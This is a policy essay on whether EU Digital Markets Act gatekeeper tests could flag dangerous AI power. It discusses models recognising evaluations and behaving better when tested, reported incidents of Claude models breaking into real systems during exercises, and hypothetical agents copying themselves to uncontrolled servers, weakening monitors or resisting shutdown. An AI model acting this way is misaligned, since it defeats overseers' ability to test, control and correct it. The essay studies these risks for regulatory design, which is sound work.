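Training compute roughly indicates what a model can do, but not how many hospitals, banks or government offices would struggle without it. A gatekeeper test partly measures dependence, so it might find dangerous power that the AI safety laws miss. When Yasar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the Commission should designate AI developers under the DMA, they wanted to keep the market open, not to prevent a catastrophe. Treating market position as a sign of catastrophic risk therefore requires combining their kind of argument with one from research on AI risk.

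### The case for looking at position

Testing how an AI system behaves is a natural way to check whether it might seek power, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) has a section on it.

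METR staff reviewed part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

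They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is a structural argument because it depends on what the models could do, not on how well they behaved. It supports the idea of a structural test, but one based on capability, not market share.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Turnover and user numbers have the advantage that a model cannot change them by recognising that it is being assessed, although a company may still dispute how its users are counted.

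Behaviour outside tests is better evidence, but it tends to be discovered late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, in that scan and discovered it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

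So a company searching its own records for this behaviour took about seven months to find one case. People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of bad goals, and later walked the letter back. A regulator relying on a conduct test would have to settle such disputes before acting.

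Waiting is also more dangerous when the harm is permanent. Competition authorities can often repair damage, as the Commission did when it made Meta let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp. Carlsmith contrasts a nuclear accident with the loss of control over a capable AI system. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to evade the people cleaning it up. A system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, so delay would make the problem harder to fix as well as larger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises governments to use modelling, simulations and experience with other technologies, as well as evidence of harms that have already happened.

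A third argument is that people could lose power without anyone doing anything wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more and more of these roles, people lose that leverage. Each step might be lawful, profitable and even popular, and no AI system would have to seek power, in which case a conduct test would find no wrongdoing.

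A gatekeeper test might not detect people losing influence as AI replaces their work. If ten thousand employers each replaced half their staff, using AI from a dozen suppliers, people would lose a great deal of influence, but none of the suppliers would necessarily become a gatekeeper. The risk of such a loss is therefore a good reason to monitor how power is distributed, but a weaker reason to monitor the market position of individual companies.

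### Holding power and seeking it

Carlsmith's argument rests on the hypothesis that a capable system that makes plans will usually have a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) formalizes a version of this hypothesis mathematically. Its definition of power is also useful for regulators because it separates having power from seeking it.

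In their model, a system moves from one state to another and receives a reward in each. The rewards represent its goal, and nobody knows in advance which goal it has. The power of a state is, roughly, how well the system could do from there on average, across all the goals it might have:

> POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the system could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula leaves out because the system's choices can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

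Suppose a system must choose between going to a village with one job, A, and a town with two jobs, B and C. Once it takes a job, it keeps that job forever. We don't know the system's goal, so we give each job a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

1. In the village, the system can only take A. Its reward averages 1/2, so the village has a power of 0.5.
2. In the town, it takes whichever of B and C it prefers. For this state, V*(s) − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times the larger of the two rewards, and the fraction at the front cancels that factor. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the town has a power of about 0.67.
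3. A city with nine jobs would have a power of 0.9.

These figures describe places, so the town has a power of 0.67 whether the system walked there or its designers put it there. Whether the system seeks power depends on what it does at the fork. A patient system goes wherever the best of the three jobs is, which is the town two times out of three. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep options open.

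The theorem covers systems that choose perfectly, but real systems are trained and make mistakes. Developers also don't pick goals at random. If they could reliably make a system prefer job A, it would walk to the village every time. The theorem therefore leaves open how often real systems will seek power. That depends on how well developers can shape their goals, which is what people disagree about.

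Booking.com's market position gives it some valuable options, such as changing its fees or the order in which hotels appear, but these are all much alike. A model that controls a laboratory's computers might have no customers and still be well placed to pursue a very wide range of goals. A market test would therefore measure only one source of options among many, and probably not the most dangerous one.

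Position is also only half of the risk. Very roughly:

> expected harm = probability of misuse × damage the holder could do

A structural test mostly measures the second factor, how much damage a system could do. If regulators cannot yet tell which systems are trustworthy, limiting that damage is the sensible place to start, even though treating a trustworthy company like a reckless one seems unfair. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that researchers can't fully explain why models misbehave in stress tests, or confidently prevent it. Until they can, judgments about the first factor, trustworthiness, will be mostly guesswork.

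### Booking.com, and other false positives

Bostoen and Monti (2025), in *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act*, reviewed the Commission's first 34 decisions on individual services, 24 of which ended in designation. They note that a company can be a gatekeeper because of one product. In the clearest case, the Commission designated only Booking.com, although Booking also owns Agoda, Priceline, Kayak and OpenTable.

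Booking.com's designation as a gatekeeper makes sense under the DMA, since many hotels depend on the site, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of catastrophic risk. If Booking.com behaved as badly as it could, hotels might go bankrupt and millions of people might lose their holidays or their card details. European tourism would suffer badly that year, but Europe would recover.

The financial threshold also causes errors. Bostoen and Monti say market value may be a poor proxy for a service's impact in the EU. Their most striking example is the social network X. The Commission found that Elon Musk ultimately controlled X, SpaceX, xAI, Neuralink and the Boring Company, so it valued them together as one undertaking. It rejected X's objection that companies with no platform business should not count. X avoided designation only because the Commission accepted that its services were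 not important gateways.

Treating businesses under common control as one looks too broad for competition law, since a rocket business doesn't make a social network harder to leave. It looks more sensible for AI risk, because somebody who controls an AI developer, a satellite network and a large social network could do things that the owner of only one of them could not.

Gatekeeper designation is a loose test for dangerous AI power. If the leading AI developers are the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the test identifies only one of the three, Alphabet. It would be too harsh to count all six other gatekeepers as errors, because Amazon and Microsoft run the clouds that much of the AI industry depends on, and Meta and ByteDance train large models themselves. But the list of gatekeepers is a poor starting point for identifying companies with dangerous AI.

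An obvious fix is to add a capability condition, so that a company must be both a gatekeeper and a developer of advanced AI. This would exclude Booking and nearly every other false positive, but the test would still miss OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Dangerous power without customers

In mid-July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model, which it called Model 2. The company rated it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which it had launched in June. Anthropic covered Model 2 in its risk report, but the DMA could not apply to the model because the company did not offer it to anybody.

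A model inside a laboratory can still do harm. It might write flawed code for its successor, copy itself to computers the company doesn't control, or weaken the monitoring meant to catch it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only Google and Meta are gatekeepers, and that status seems unlikely to affect what an agent could do on a company's servers.

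Companies' own rules may not close this gap. Calvin also complains, according to Mowshowitz, that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A company whose models change every few months may well need that flexibility, but it also leaves outsiders relying on the company's judgment about its most capable systems.

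Open-weight models can be dangerous without giving their developers a gatekeeper's power. The developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and build on it without permission. Often nobody knows how many people use the model. This is excellent for competition, and a gatekeeper test would rightly leave the developer alone. But if the model had a dangerous capability, it would be available to everybody and no one could withdraw it.

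Companies that host open-weight models for others could become gatekeepers, so the test could cover some uses of these models. But someone who wanted to use one to design a weapon would presumably run it in private, where the test would not apply.

These mismatches fit in a small table:

| | Does not develop advanced AI | Develops advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Booking | Alphabet |
| Not a gatekeeper | Airbnb | OpenAI, Anthropic, the maker of a strong open-weight model |

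Market position and dangerous power don't always go together. If they did, only the top right and bottom left cells would have entries, but the bottom right cell contains two of the three leading developers, including the one whose unreleased model prompted a risk report.

A regulator could cover that cell by joining the two conditions with "or" where California's law uses "and". It would then designate any company that develops very capable AI or whose AI a great many people depend on. Booking would stay out because only dependence on AI would count. The second condition would add companies whose models are unremarkable but have come to run hospitals or power grids.

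Even this measures only one company at a time. In Carlsmith's fifth premise, humanity loses power through the combined effect of many systems, and he puts less weight than some other writers on a single actor taking over. A thousand small companies, each well below any threshold, could all run copies of one model with a hidden fault.

### Could an AI agent be an undertaking?

If the danger comes from an AI system, its provider may not be the right thing to designate. For example, if an agent sells translations online, keeps the income and uses it to rent its own servers, it might seem odd to look for a company behind it.

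EU competition law applies to any entity engaged in economic activity, regardless of its legal status or how it is financed. The Court of Justice established this in *Höfner and Elser* (1991), a dispute over headhunters' fees that turned on whether competition law covered Germany's public employment office. The DMA defines an "undertaking" in almost the same way. Offering translations for money is economic activity, so lacking legal personality would not by itself rule out an agent that sells them. It remains unclear whether software can be an "entity", which the Court did not consider in 1991.

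For most agents, though, the question would never arise. In *Becu* (1999), the Court held that dock workers were not undertakings in their own right, because they formed part of the businesses they worked for. An agent that acts on a company's instructions is in a similar position. The X decision supports the same view, since the Commission traced control up to one man. If somebody can redirect, retrain or turn off the translation agent, that person probably has decisive influence over it, and the agent belongs to their undertaking.

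That leaves an agent that nobody controls, perhaps because it copied itself to servers its developer doesn't know about. It could fit the functional definition, but designating it would achieve very little. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), an ordinary competition case, the Court said that the Commission must attribute an infringement to a legal person on whom it can impose a fine. The agent has no registered office and legally owns nothing. In practice, the authorities would go to the company renting out the servers and would rely on the police rather than the DMA.

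A more likely problem is a company that humans control only formally. Its directors might approve whatever an AI system recommends because the advice has usually been good and they no longer have staff who could check it. The Commission would correctly designate the company under the law, but it could question only the people who approve the system's decisions.

Designating the company still seems right in such a case. Its directors can sign contracts, hand over documents and pay fines, and the threat of a fine might encourage them to hire people who can check the advice. This works as long as the company can make the system do what a regulator orders, so a redesigned test would need to find out whether it can.

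### Three years of figures

The DMA's presumption needs three years of user numbers. In METR (2026)'s original estimate, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate:

> 2^(36/7) ≈ 35

If agents could complete one-hour tasks at the start of the three years, they would be able to complete tasks of about 35 hours, most of a working week, by the end. Even if a qualitative designation moved at the pace of the cloud cases, where duties started almost nineteen months after the investigation opened, the length of task agents could complete would grow more than sixfold in that time.

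The current pace is probably faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research likely caused most of the speedup.

Capability tests are quicker, but they are becoming too easy to find the limits of the strongest models. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it didn't have enough difficult tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant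 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

User numbers have no such ceiling, because 200 million people are as easy to count as 20 million, however capable the product. The three-year wait also makes some sense for entrenchment, because dependence on AI will usually build up more slowly than AI improves. A hospital, for example, takes years to replace its records system, retrain its staff and lose the ability to work the old way.

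A model that could take over its developer's servers or help someone make a virus would be dangerous on its first day, before it had gained any market position. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on market position alone, because changing the waiting period wouldn't fix it. Even if the Commission counted users every week, the count would begin only after release.

### A verdict or a trigger

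How much damage a bad threshold does depends largely on what happens to the companies that cross it. Under the DMA, a company that crosses all the thresholds is designated a gatekeeper unless it successfully rebuts the presumption that it is one. A threshold can instead require only that someone look more closely.

Suppose 205 companies build or use AI on a large scale, and five of them hold risk-relevant power. If a test based on market position flags four of those five and 20 of the other 200, then one in six of the 24 flagged companies holds risk-relevant power.

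The test is a poor way to reach a verdict. Twenty companies would take on heavy duties for no good reason, they would all go to court, and the regulator would lose much of its authority. It is rather useful as a trigger for closer scrutiny, because it cuts the regulator's list from 205 companies to 24 and keeps four of the five dangerous ones. The other twenty would then have to answer questions and perhaps let in an outside evaluator. Both uses miss the fifth dangerous company, and having a list may make the regulator feel safer than it should.

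Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect but necessary. They mostly have in mind thresholds that trigger requirements for a company to disclose information, have an outside assessment or report incidents. They also want governments to be able to replace the measure when it stops working, not only adjust the number. Under the DMA, replacing the measure would take a new law.

Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a trigger in the form of an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning can be warranted even when the risk is low.

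The example also shows how triggers go wrong. Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured itself against it and decided in August what the measurement meant. On 10 November, five days after METR published its doubts, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had extensive access to unpublished data for its own assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

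That is a legitimate worry, and it may even be a safety worry, but it means the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence. A trigger set by law would work better if the regulator could see such evidence itself, and if somebody other than the company decided whether the threshold had been crossed. Market figures would make that decision harder to dispute. They may be most useful as an inexpensive way to choose which companies to investigate.

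### What a better test might measure

A redesigned test could keep the DMA's structural approach but measure different things. Four criteria seem promising: how much people depend on a system, how easily it can be replaced, what resources it controls, and whether people can switch it off. Each has some basis in existing law or research, though mostly in work on other problems.

Dependence is already close to the centre of the DMA. Bostoen and Monti suggest that gatekeeper power may be less about dominating a market than about businesses being economically dependent on a platform. A test for catastrophic risk would count the functions that stop when the service does and weigh them by how badly people need them, so one emergency call centre that relies on the service should count for more than a million people who ask it for recipes.

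EU financial law has a similar test. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022) lets supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the financial system. They consider how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the banks and insurers that rely on the company are, which of those firms' functions depend on it, and how easily the firms could replace it. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A year later, the Commission left Google Cloud out of its DMA cloud designations. The two tests measure different things, but an outage at Google Cloud could disrupt a bank that relies on it, whatever Google's market share.

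Replaceability also appears in the rules for very large banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores banks on size, connections to other institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard it would be for others to take over their services. Each counts for a fifth of the score. Banks above a cut-off must hold more capital, whether or not they have acted recklessly. This may be the best precedent for the proposal, because regulators adopted this test of position to prevent a catastrophe.

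An AI version of the test could measure how long a customer would need to switch to another model, preferably by making some customers try it. It would also have to check that the replacement product does not run on the same model.

The third criterion is resources. A company's financial strength and access to other resources are already factors in German competition law, and work by Carlsmith and by Turner and colleagues explains why resources matter even when nobody knows what a system's goals are. For an AI system, the relevant facts might be how much computing power it can direct, how much money it can spend without approval, and which other systems it has passwords for. This criterion would have covered Model 2, which the DMA could not. Its weakness is that only the developer has this information, and the developer may not have compiled it.

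Discussion of switching AI systems off has focused more on how the systems behave. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can stop its owner from turning it off. In this model, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what its owner wants and treats the owner's decision as information. Recent proposals in the US Congress for a "kill switch" are more practical, but they are also about whether the switch works.

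A structural test would also check whether people could use an AI system's off switch without causing serious harm. For example, a system might allocate beds, order drugs and schedule operations for all of a country's hospitals, years after the staff who used to do these jobs had left. Even if the off switch worked perfectly and the system never resisted, turning it off for a week would kill people. A health minister who suspected that something was wrong with the system, but wasn't sure, would probably leave it running.

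Regulators could find out how bad this problem is by holding drills, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. They might switch a system off for an hour, then for a day, and record what stopped working. A drill would measure both dependence and replaceability, and a company would find the results hard to dispute. It would also be expensive and somewhat dangerous where it would be most informative, so regulators would need a cheaper test to decide where to hold one.
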